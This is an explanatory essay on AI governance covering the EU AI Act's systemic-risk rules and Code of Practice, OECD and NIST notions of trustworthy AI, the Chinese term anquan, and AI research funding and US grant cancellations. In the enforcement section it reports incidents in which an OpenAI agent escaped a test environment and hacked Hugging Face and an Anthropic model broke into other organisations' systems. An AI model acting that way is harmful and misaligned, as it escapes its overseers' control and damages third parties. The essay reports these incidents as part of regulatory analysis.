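The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use. This suited a program for ranking job applicants, but not a large language model, which has no single intended use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Council (the EU's member governments) and the Parliament were still amending the proposal. Both added provisions for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the final Act has separate duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

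Under Article 3, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the models.

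The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps on a computer). The Commission can change this threshold and can also designate models below it as having systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

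The definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, so discrimination can in principle qualify. *Recital 110* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control, but also harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and invasion of privacy. However, the definition requires the risk to be "specific" to advanced capabilities. A developer can argue that discrimination is not, because simple hiring software can discriminate and did so long before large language models. That argument is much harder to make about a model that helps a novice build a biological weapon.

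The EU had already used "systemic risks" more broadly in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. That law requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, which expressly include effects on fundamental rights such as the right to non-discrimination. The focus on weapons and loss of control therefore came from the definition and the people who turned it into a list, not from the term itself.

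### The Code of Practice

That list is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must show by other means that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk and builds on safety frameworks some companies had already written.

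Signatories must always assess four risks under this chapter:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people making high-stakes decisions.

For each one, the developer must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, and go ahead only if the risk stays within that limit. As in the structure that Laux and colleagues criticised, the company sets the limit and the regulator reviews its reasons.

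Discrimination was on the main list in the first draft, in November 2024. By the third draft, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. The Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that this made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting over the treatment of risks to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that a code of practice must not narrow what legislators had agreed. Their complaint is serious because the Act's definition mentions fundamental rights and the drafters had no power to amend it.

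The drafters' justification is in the Code's criteria, which follow the legal definition. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The final version also partly addressed the critics' objections by requiring signatories to run a structured search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But the developer decides whether any risk it finds is systemic. A company must therefore test whether its model could help with weapons, however serious it thinks the danger is, but it can consider discrimination, conclude that it is not a systemic risk and stop assessing it.

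The drafters could have kept discrimination on the compulsory list without stretching the text very far. They were right that advanced capabilities are not the usual cause of discrimination, but the Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to a model's reach, and even a small bias could matter in a model used by thousands of products.

### A hiring tool and a weapon

Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants, and it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists systems that assess whether somebody can get a job among its examples of high risk. The developer, or "provider" in the Act's terms, must look for bias in the data, correct it, document the system and design it so that people can supervise it. For a hiring tool, the provider certifies its own compliance. The employer, or "deployer", must put competent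 people in charge, monitor the results, and tell applicants and employees that it uses the tool. Most private employers do not have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights.

A national market surveillance authority, the kind of agency that checks product safety, enforces these duties. Equality bodies can get the documents they need through this authority. A provider that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The unequal rejection rate does not by itself breach the Act, because the Act sets no maximum gap between groups. Equality law determines whether the employer has discriminated, and it applies with or without the AI Act.

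If a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, gives a user working instructions for a chemical weapon, the user may be committing a crime under national law. The provider should have tested the model for this ability before release, added safeguards and kept monitoring for misuse afterwards. If somebody dies or suffers serious harm as a result, the provider must report the incident. Only the Commission's AI Office has the power to check compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One dangerous answer does not prove a breach, since the provider may have taken reasonable precautions that failed.

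So the law does not set lower fines for discrimination. The larger difference is in when the duties start. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2025 as the start of the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties for hiring tools were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a month before, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

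The hiring tool's provider may never have to comply. If it sold even one copy of that type before the new date and does not significantly change the design afterwards, it is exempt and can keep selling copies. The main exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Software companies change their products often, so many will eventually lose the exemption, but they now have a reason to release early and make few changes.

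A third case falls between these two. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then have to look for bias in a model built by another company, which may already have decided that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

The official reason for the delay was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell providers how to comply, and many countries had not set up their authorities. General-purpose models did not have to wait for either, because they had a Code written in under a year and a single regulator in Brussels. These practical differences explain the delay at least as well as a preference for AI safety over AI ethics would. In the same Omnibus, legislators banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people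 without their consent. They also allowed more companies to use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, to check for bias. Still, the delay means that for 28 months the Act gives developers of frontier models legal duties about systemic risk but gives developers of hiring tools none about bias.

### How the Commission is using its new powers

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the first formal requests for information, sent to providers of the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. All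 three subjects come from the Safety and Security chapter, and none concerns discrimination.

OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after incidents in the summer, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Separately, one of Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three other organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office did not think these were enough. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not fined anyone under these powers.

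The case may depend on definitions. Article 3 excludes from the term "general-purpose AI model" any model used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Recital 110, under which systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life, gives this view some support, but a recital cannot override an article. The Commission's position would be stronger if the models were already on sale when the tests took place. If they were not, a model that broke out of a laboratory and attacked other organisations may not have posed a "systemic risk" in the legal sense, although loss of control is one of the four risks that developers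 must always assess.

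## How the OECD's wording spread to other governments and to technical standards

Many governments outside the EU know the term "trustworthy AI" from the OECD's AI Principles of May 2019, which are shorter and less demanding than the Brussels Guidelines. The Principles were easy to sign because they fill only a few pages, have no assessment list and leave nearly every decision to whoever adopts them. Forty-two countries signed at the start. Less than three weeks later, the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed its own version.

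### How the OECD wrote its principles

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to convene experts on principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI", according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group had over 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) mentions representatives of 20 governments and people from business, trade unions, civil society and science. The Brussels group published its draft, already titled "trustworthy AI", halfway through these meetings, so the OECD's experts may have taken the phrase from it.

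The OECD addressed five principles to everyone involved with AI:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet and reduce inequality.
- Human-centred values and fairness: developers and users of AI should respect the rule of law, human rights, privacy and democratic values.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its results.
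- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse.
- Accountability: those who build and run a system answer for it.

The document then gives governments five recommendations, on matters such as research funding and retraining workers. One is to promote technical standards for trustworthy AI. The document defines five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not "trustworthy AI", so readers have to infer that it means AI whose makers follow the principles.

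OECD recommendations are not legally binding, though the organisation expects governments that sign up to them to do their best to carry them out. American supporters stressed that the text required little. USCIB (2019), a business association whose members had sat in the expert group, pointed out that the principles "are not prescriptive". Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, linked them to "flexible, light touch policy environments", as Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* reported.

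The OECD deliberately avoided the word "ethics". *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post it published in 2024, says that ethics depends on values that differ between cultures, so the organisation preferred more specific terms such as "fairness" and "transparency". The post is useful because organisations rarely explain their choice of words, but it appeared five years after the decision. The reasoning is also doubtful, because people disagree about fairness at least as much as about ethics.

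The ministerial statement of the G20 (2019) had an annex of AI principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation" and described them as non-binding. The principles include respect for democratic values, which China and Saudi Arabia would hardly have accepted as an obligation. In the annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without agreeing to them. A year later the ministers supported both parts and promised to advance them "in accordance with national priorities" (reprinted in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers Agree to Realize Digital Technologies*).

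### What other governments took from them

In a review of the principles' first five years, the OECD (2024) concluded that governments were putting them into practice. Of the 46 governments that had adhered by then, 41 had a national AI strategy, and the OECD's database listed 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. These figures show a lot of activity, but they don't show whether the principles caused it. Governments report their own initiatives, and the principles are broad enough that almost any AI policy fits under one of them. The OECD's examples for the transparency principle include a law that France passed in 2016, three years before the principles existed.

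The OECD's definition of an "AI system" is a better example of its influence. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. The EU then used the revised definition in the AI Act, and the Council of Europe used it in its treaty on AI and human rights. In a law, this definition determines which products the rules apply to, so the OECD's wording helped create legal duties, though through a technical definition rather than the word "trustworthy".

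### Safety in the 2024 revision

Under the 2019 principle on safety, AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk". In May 2024 ministers changed "safety risk" to "safety and/or security risks" and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service any system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour".

In its review, the OECD explains the new clause by referring to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. So a concern from AI safety in the narrow sense, which the Brussels experts had reduced to a footnote in 2019, affected the OECD's text five years later. The clause does not mention loss of control, though, and it also applies to faulty welfare software. In its blog post on the revision, the OECD even wrote that the principles address "tangible" risks,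 such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The general wording suited both governments that worried about losing control of AI and those that thought this far-fetched.

Most of the other changes concerned AI ethics. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such texts, lists new provisions on misinformation and on protecting information integrity. The OECD also added references to labour rights, intellectual property and environmental sustainability. It moved risk management from the safety principle to accountability because developers need to manage every kind of risk, not just threats to safety.

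### "Trustworthy" in US documents

American officials began using the word "trustworthy" at about the same time. In February 2019, in his first executive order on AI, President Trump told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, to write a plan for standards supporting "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The order did not require anyone who built or used AI to make it trustworthy.

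The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) put "trustworthy" in its title and set nine principles for federal agencies, including that their AI should be lawful, accurate, safe and understandable. Access Partnership's *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote the Use of Trustworthy AI* notes that the principles did not cover the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. The principles say "Agencies shall ensure", but some add qualifiers such as "as appropriate and to the extent practicable". The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes the order as "guidance". The firmest duty was to draw up an inventory of AI uses, which GovCDOIQ's *EO 13960 Promoting the Use of Trustworthy AI in the Federal Government* mentions. An agency can do that without deciding what "trustworthy" means. Congress later told the president's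 budget director to "consider" the nine principles when writing guidance on AI, in a law reproduced by CustomsMobile.

The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, required NIST to develop within two years a voluntary framework for other organizations to use in managing the risks of AI. Congress asked for common definitions of the "aspects of trustworthiness" and named a dozen, including safety, privacy, fairness and explainability.

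NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In it, a trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: it does what its users need, consistently. NIST treats this as the basis for the rest.
- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected changes.
- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them.
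- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it works and what its outputs mean.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed.

The rest of the framework is a procedure for assigning responsibility for risks, identifying them, measuring them and deciding what to do about them. NIST acknowledged that the characteristics can conflict, for example when a more accurate system is harder to explain, and left each organisation to decide how much of one to give up for another.

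NIST drew on the OECD to describe the stages in an AI system's life. It took several definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published a vocabulary of trustworthiness in 2022. ISO defines reliability, for instance, as performing as required without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers use the same kind of definition for pumps and brakes, and it can be tested. Inclusive growth, the OECD's first principle, has no counterpart among NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Similarly, societal well-being was the requirement that the AI Act left almost entirely voluntary. In both cases the wording lost much of its social content as it became more technical.

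In October 2023 President Biden signed an order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. Until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, companies training the most powerful models had to tell the government about their plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. This duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined by their size and their potential to help with weapons or cyberattacks or to evade human control. The order did not define "trustworthy". Coleman and colleagues suggest why safety is easier to regulate: engineers can express it in standards and measurements, while trust depends on the relationship between the people involved and on what is at stake for them.

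### Whether researchers and governments mean the same thing

Governments that ask for trustworthy AI need researchers to work on what those governments mean by the term. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024), three researchers at Georgetown University, compared the vocabulary of governments and AI researchers. They read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and marked the recurring terms by hand. They also searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI publications from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords, mostly from NIST's framework, and found at least one keyword in 322,209 of them. To see how scientists used each keyword, they reviewed the 50 most cited papers from 2021 that contained it.

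Six terms appeared in the policies of all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Researchers wrote most often about reliability, robustness, safety, security and bias, so only security was on both lists. In 2021 "reliability" appeared in 14,812 papers and "accountability" in 276.

The same word could also mean different things:

- Reliability: over half of the 50 papers used it in NIST's sense. About a third were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine.
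- Safety: about half matched NIST's definition. Most of the others used AI to make construction, medicine or manufacturing safer.
- Security: the most common use was AI for cybersecurity, not the security of AI systems themselves. Eight papers mentioned it only in passing, in phrases such as "food security".
- Bias: nearly two-thirds meant a technical feature of an algorithm, which may be harmless or even necessary, and not unfair treatment. In an earlier analysis, CSET, a Georgetown research centre, had found an even split.

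A ministry that counts papers to measure its country's work on safe AI would therefore get a misleading answer. A paper on a hospital scheduling program that prevents accidents would count, even if nobody had checked whether the program itself was safe. The keywords also match routine remarks such as "our method produces reliable results", which could appear in almost any paper.

Governments also differ on the details. In Australia and the UK, accountability includes a chance for affected people to challenge a decision, while Canada names the official responsible for each automated system. Canada treats fairness mainly as a matter of procedure, such as the right to an impartial decision-maker and to reasons for the decision. Only the United States discusses intellectual property along with privacy.

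Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that the differences are real but that governments and researchers could overcome them. Their choice of countries favours this conclusion, because all five adhere to the OECD's principles and the four besides the United States are close American allies. A comparison that included China or India would be a harder test. The study also cannot show whether NIST's definitions influenced scientists, because the papers it examined predate the framework.

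### Companies and the European Commission

*Talking Past Each Other?*, a 2024 conference paper by Evers, compares how the European Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023. Evers asked whether they used the same words, and then whether they meant the same things by them.

All three used nearly identical words, but the meanings were less alike. They all had principles on safety, privacy, accountability and fairness, and only Google had no separate principle on transparency. For the Commission, transparency included explaining the business model behind a system, while the companies' statements were too general to show whether they agreed. On fairness, all three wrote mainly about biased data and technical ways to correct it. Only the Commission also mentioned unfair competition and price-fixing. Google argued that dealing with fairness early saves engineers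 from fixing a product after launch.

Evers uses the Brussels Guidelines as a main source for the Commission's views, but the expert group that wrote them included Google, so some of the similarity is unsurprising.

The agreement weakened once the Commission planned a binding law. All three still favoured sorting uses by risk, but the Commission wanted one law for all sectors, with rules on how developers manage their data and test their systems. The companies wanted separate rules for each sector, and targets they could meet in their own way. They had also thought voluntary principles were enough, while the Commission saw them as a step towards legislation.

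Evers does not claim to prove that the proposed law caused the change, and two companies are a small sample. The companies may have held these views all along but had no reason to state them while the rules were voluntary. Either way, their earlier agreement on principles was a poor guide to what they would accept as law.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security. Longer terms can be precise: *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity, *guojia anquan* is national security, and engineers use *gongneng anquan* for the functional safety of machines. But officials often write just "AI *anquan*", which is ambiguous.

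In September 2024 China's national standards committee for cybersecurity issued a document with the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It covers risks including biased algorithms, leaked data, attacks on models, insecure supply chains, help with making weapons, and AI that escapes human control. English speakers would divide these among AI ethics, AI safety and AI security. Earlier that year the same committee had published requirements for generative AI services with a list of 31 *anquan* (safety or security) risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". English translators have called that document both "Basic Safety Requirements" and "Basic Security Requirements", though neither title would lead an English reader to expect rules on political speech.

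Since 2014 Chinese leaders have promoted a doctrine of national security that extends to the economy, culture and technology. They would presumably want broad AI rules in any language, so the word is probably not the main reason for this breadth. English-speaking officials can write equally broad rules, as Biden's order showed. But Chinese officials can put all these risks under one heading without deciding which kind of protection comes first. When the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of its AI institute, it announced a change of priorities that the plain Chinese translation of the name does not convey.

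In international talks, governments tend to treat safety and security differently. They may share what they know about a safety defect, as they do after air accidents, but they tend to keep security weaknesses secret. An American official can therefore offer to cooperate on AI safety while restricting chip exports on national security grounds. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security, so the offer can sound inconsistent.

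In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, almost the same phrase as in Biden's order. The Chinese title uses *anquan* for "safe", but *anquan* can also mean "secure", so the title uses *kekao* ("reliable") for "secure". The mismatch did little harm because the resolution is not binding. It would matter more in an agreement to exchange test results or report incidents, because each side would have to know which events counted.

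Negotiators can avoid the problem by naming the specific thing they want to prevent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could state this without a word for safety or security.

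## Public research grants for trustworthy, responsible and ethical AI

Governments have also used these terms in the titles of calls for research proposals, but a call's detailed conditions often matter more than its title.

### A Horizon Europe call on trustworthy AI

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, quickly adopted the language of the 2019 Guidelines. The first topic in a call that closed in October 2021 was "Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI", which is also the title of Ideal-ist's page for applicants. Its subtitle was "Scientific excellence boosting industrial competitiveness". Ideal-ist lists €36 million for the topic, out of €206 million for the whole call, and counts 38 proposals for it out of the call's 206.

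The title names two of the expert group's seven requirements, robustness and transparency, and a small part of a third, environmental well-being. It leaves out privacy, human oversight, fairness and accountability. Fairness had its own topic in the same call. The European Commission's *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)* explains that bias can come from the training data, the algorithm or the way people interpret the results. Besides producing better software, projects were supposed to involve more people from underrepresented groups in designing AI, according to Ideal-ist's *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)*. Each project could expect €3 million to €3.5 million, according to URJC's *Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI (RIA)* (2021), a notice by a university in Madrid.

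Under Horizon Europe's general rules, a proposal must match at least part of the topic description. Outside experts then score it for excellence, impact and quality of implementation. The first rule excludes few applicants. A 2022 health call drew 412 proposals, over half of them for a topic on "trustworthy" AI tools that predict the risk of chronic disease. DevelopmentAid's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) tools* reproduces the results for the whole call, in which four proposals were inadmissible, seven were ineligible, and only 73 scored above the threshold. If a topic's wording keeps people out, it probably does so by lowering their scores or discouraging them from applying.

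Other conditions are harder to satisfy with good wording. A 2023 topic, "Efficient trustworthy AI", had €35 million for projects of €7 million to €9 million each, enough for four or five. According to EKT's *A human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies*, a presentation for Greek applicants, each project also had to reach technology readiness level 4 or 5. The team therefore had to produce a technology and test it in a laboratory or a realistic setting, which lawyers and philosophers could not do without engineers.

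By 2024 the Commission was asking applicants more directly to use the expert group's work. University of Calgary's *Horizon Europe* reproduces part of a topic called "Explainable and Robust AI", under which projects had to help AI systems "meet the requirements of Trustworthy AI". Applicants also had to include social scientists and humanities scholars, but only "where appropriate". The topic belonged to a call under the heading "A human-centred and ethical development of digital and industrial technologies", and Welcomeurope, a site about EU funding, gives the budget:

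| Topic in the 2024 call | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI models: new kinds of data and more capabilities | €50 million | 69% |
| Explainable and robust AI | €15 million | 21% |
| Work on international technical standards | €6 million | 8% |
| Digital humanism | €1.5 million | 2% |

More than two-thirds of the money under an "ethical" heading was therefore for making AI models more capable. Digital humanism, the topic closest to ethics and social research, received 2%, which was for coordination and support rather than research projects. It still attracted 23 of the call's 183 proposals, and the Commission funded one of the 23, according to DevelopmentAid's *Digital Humanism*. The table probably understates the share of law, ethics and social research, because a team working on explainable AI may employ a lawyer or a sociologist, though it could also decide that neither was appropriate.

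### British and American programmes

In Britain, the Arts and Humanities Research Council is spending £15.9 million on BRAID, a programme based at the University of Edinburgh that runs from 2022 to 2028. That is more than ten times what the EU offered for digital humanism. BRAID began as a response to a 2022 call titled "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem". Its team's fields include moral philosophy, law, art, design, social science and journalism, according to Tollon and Vallor, who wrote their history of responsible AI for the programme.

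The funder's remit explains the difference in who gets funded better than the choice between "responsible" and "trustworthy" does. A council for the arts and humanities funds philosophers and artists whatever it calls the programme, and an EU partnership with the AI and robotics industry mostly funds engineers.

Britain's main research funder, UK Research and Innovation, also paid for a Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. In one of its projects, DAISY, two universities working with a group of Yorkshire hospitals built a prototype robot to help assess patients arriving at emergency departments. The aim was to shorten waits and reduce doctors' workload. A later network, Responsible AI UK, brings together academics, companies and officials.

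Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws lessons from these and other projects, suggests that funding under these names has produced more agreement on principles than changes in practice. Most organisations now accept similar principles, but hospitals and law firms often cannot tell what those principles require of them day to day. Developers rarely give a system's future users a real part in designing it, especially with large language models. The paper also says many AI professionals see governance as an unwelcome burden. Much of this comes from a workshop of people already working in the field, who have an interest in finding that more work is needed, but the criticisms also apply to their own programmes.

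The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research outside medicine, has used both "fairness" and "trustworthy". It ran a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon from 2019, and in 2023 it announced an Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. Amazon's involvement shows that "fairness" was acceptable to a large company as well as to academics.

### Do researchers relabel their work?

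Researchers have an obvious reason to describe their existing work in the language of the latest funding call, as scientists did with "nanotechnology". With AI, some of the evidence shows only that relabelling would be easy. Responsible AI UK wrote its paper on *trustworthy* AI with the European Trustworthy AI Association, and treats "responsible" and "trustworthy" as near synonyms. A proposal for a hospital robot such as DAISY could plausibly have gone to a programme on trustworthy systems, responsible AI or health care. We can't tell from the grant's title whether DAISY's team changed the design to make it more trustworthy or changed only the application.

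There is better evidence that applicants add words because a funder rewards them. The NSF judges every proposal on its scientific merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society. A 2010 law lists seven goals for broader impacts, including increasing the participation of women and underrepresented groups in science. This gave physicists and computer scientists a reason to add a paragraph about diversity to proposals on other subjects.

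Many of them seem to have done so. An Urban Institute text analysis found words such as "diverse", "underrepresented" and "equitable" in about half of the NSF grants that the government had not cancelled by 2025, as the conservative news site Campus Reform reported in *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs*. "Diverse" is also an ordinary word, so the figure overstates the effect, but it is hard to believe that half of all NSF grants were about diversity.

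That is stronger evidence of added paragraphs than of relabelled research. Only comparing a group's work before and after it adopted a new title could show relabelling.

Since 2025, researchers have instead had an incentive to avoid certain words. The web page *NSF flagged keywords* lists 698 terms that can attract unwelcome attention and links to suggested replacements. Some researchers evidently wanted this advice, though a list of replacements doesn't show how many used it.

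### The words behind the American cancellations

The list of flagged terms came from a report that Senator Ted Cruz published in October 2024. His staff used a program to search more than 32,000 descriptions of NSF projects for words they associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They flagged 3,483 grants worth over $2 billion, more than a tenth of all those awarded between January 2021 and April 2024. The largest paid for computing that scientists use in AI research, according to NCSA's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*. Education Week (2025) reported that ProPublica found many grants on the list that had nothing to do with DEI. For example, the word "diversity" seemed enough to flag research on plant biodiversity.

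In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI. The National Science Foundation's *Statement of NSF priorities* (2025), issued on 18 April, said that projects should not favour some groups over others. It also said the agency would stop supporting research to combat "misinformation" if the research could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech. In an FAQ, the agency told applicants that there was "not a list of words" to avoid.

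In July 2026, however, the NSF told a court that it had chosen which existing grants to end by using an internal tool to search for a list of terms from the Cruz report. According to Higher Ed Dive, the agency had not assessed each grant individually or considered what the researchers would lose. The NSF could argue that its earlier answer was only about new proposals, but an applicant would still have found it misleading.

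The list includes "biases", "discrimination", "prejudice", "equitable", "hate speech", "historically" and "institutional". These words are hard to avoid in a proposal on AI ethics. A search for them can also catch purely technical work, since AI researchers often use "bias" in the technical sense that Toney-Wails and colleagues found. None of the published examples is a typical term in AI safety in the narrow sense. A project to make a hiring program treat women fairly was therefore more likely to be flagged than a project to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward function, even if the two used similar mathematics.

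A flagged word did not always end a grant. By May 2025 the NSF had terminated around 1,700 grants, and slightly more than half of those in a public database were on the Cruz list. That is fewer than a thousand of the 3,483 grants Cruz had flagged, although some of the others may have already finished. In the Urban Institute's comparison, nearly 90% of cancelled grants contained DEI-related words, but so did about half of those that continued. Officials, or the cost-cutters sent to the agency by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), must have used other criteria as well.

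The best evidence about particular grants comes from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, because it told the court which phrases had triggered some of its cancellations. Higher Ed Dive reported that it flagged a study of diabetes in pregnancy among Asian Americans for the phrase "health equality". The NSF supplied a list of terminated grants but did not match them to words. The search terms clearly influenced the NSF's choices, but claims about which word ended a particular AI grant are usually guesses.

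### Which AI projects lost money

The first wave, in April 2025, ended about 430 grants worth $328 million. They included work on detecting deepfakes, on AI and on election security, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). DOGE gave lower figures, 402 grants and $233 million in savings. Reporters and advocacy groups have identified several of the AI projects that lost money:

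- Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI, which she had thought "totally safe". She received no explanation but suspected the word "misinformation" in the summary, as Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported.
- A computer scientist was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, a project mentioned in the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*.
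- Arizona State University had $2.4 million for "Black Girls as Creators", on racial and gender equity in AI education. Judicial Watch, a conservative advocacy group, approvingly lists it among the cuts.

The White House's 2026 budget request kept funding for AI research at its existing level while cutting what it called "woke social, behavioral, and economic sciences", Michigan Public (2025) reported. The grant cancellations sometimes worked against the administration's own plans for AI. The Hechinger Report found that at least two of the terminated studies were about improving AI education, which Trump had promised to promote in a 23 April order.

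Education and social science lost the most grants. Of the about 1,700 grants terminated by 21 May, 800 were in science education and nearly 300 in the social sciences, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* lists 1,552 grants as still cancelled in late August, with about $860 million unspent, and another 417 as possibly reinstated.

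### What the courts decided

Six University of California researchers sued in June 2025. Within three weeks, Judge Rita Lin ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to researchers across the university, and the NSF reinstated 114 awards. Lin relied on two arguments, which later courts treated very differently.

The first claim was that the agencies had acted arbitrarily by ending grants with form letters that did not discuss the individual projects. In August 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a case about medical research, that such claims are claims for money the government owes and belong in the Court of Federal Claims. This made it much harder to get a grant back quickly. For the same reason, a judge in Washington declined the following month to restore about $1 billion in NSF grants, according to Higher Ed Dive.

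The other argument, based on freedom of speech, has survived. In *Thakur v. Trump*, decided on 26 May 2026, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. Officials had picked out grants because the recipients seemed to express views in favour of DEI or environmental justice, whatever programme the money came from. But the judges reversed the part of Lin's order that rested on the form letters. Earlier that month, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) had gone further in a case about humanities grants, finding that the mass termination violated both freedom of speech and equal protection.

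On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the administration's appeal in the California case. It gave no reasons, and a refusal does not mean the justices agree with the ruling, but the restored grants stay in place for now. The government had ended more than $900 million in grants to the university, and almost all have been restored, according to *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to cancel UC research grants over DEI* (Zinshteyn, 2026). The California ruling does not cover other universities, so a researcher in Colorado who received the same form letter cannot use it to recover a grant.

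The case is still open. The researchers asked Lin for a final judgment in July 2026, based partly on the keyword lists. The administration maintains that it is allowed to stop paying for research that no longer fits its priorities, and The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) notes that the administration could return to the Supreme Court after a final judgment. In a separate case brought by 23 states and the District of Columbia, another judge ruled in July that agencies cannot end existing grants solely because a new administration has different priorities. The plaintiffs in that case did not ask for the lost grants back, according to News From The States.

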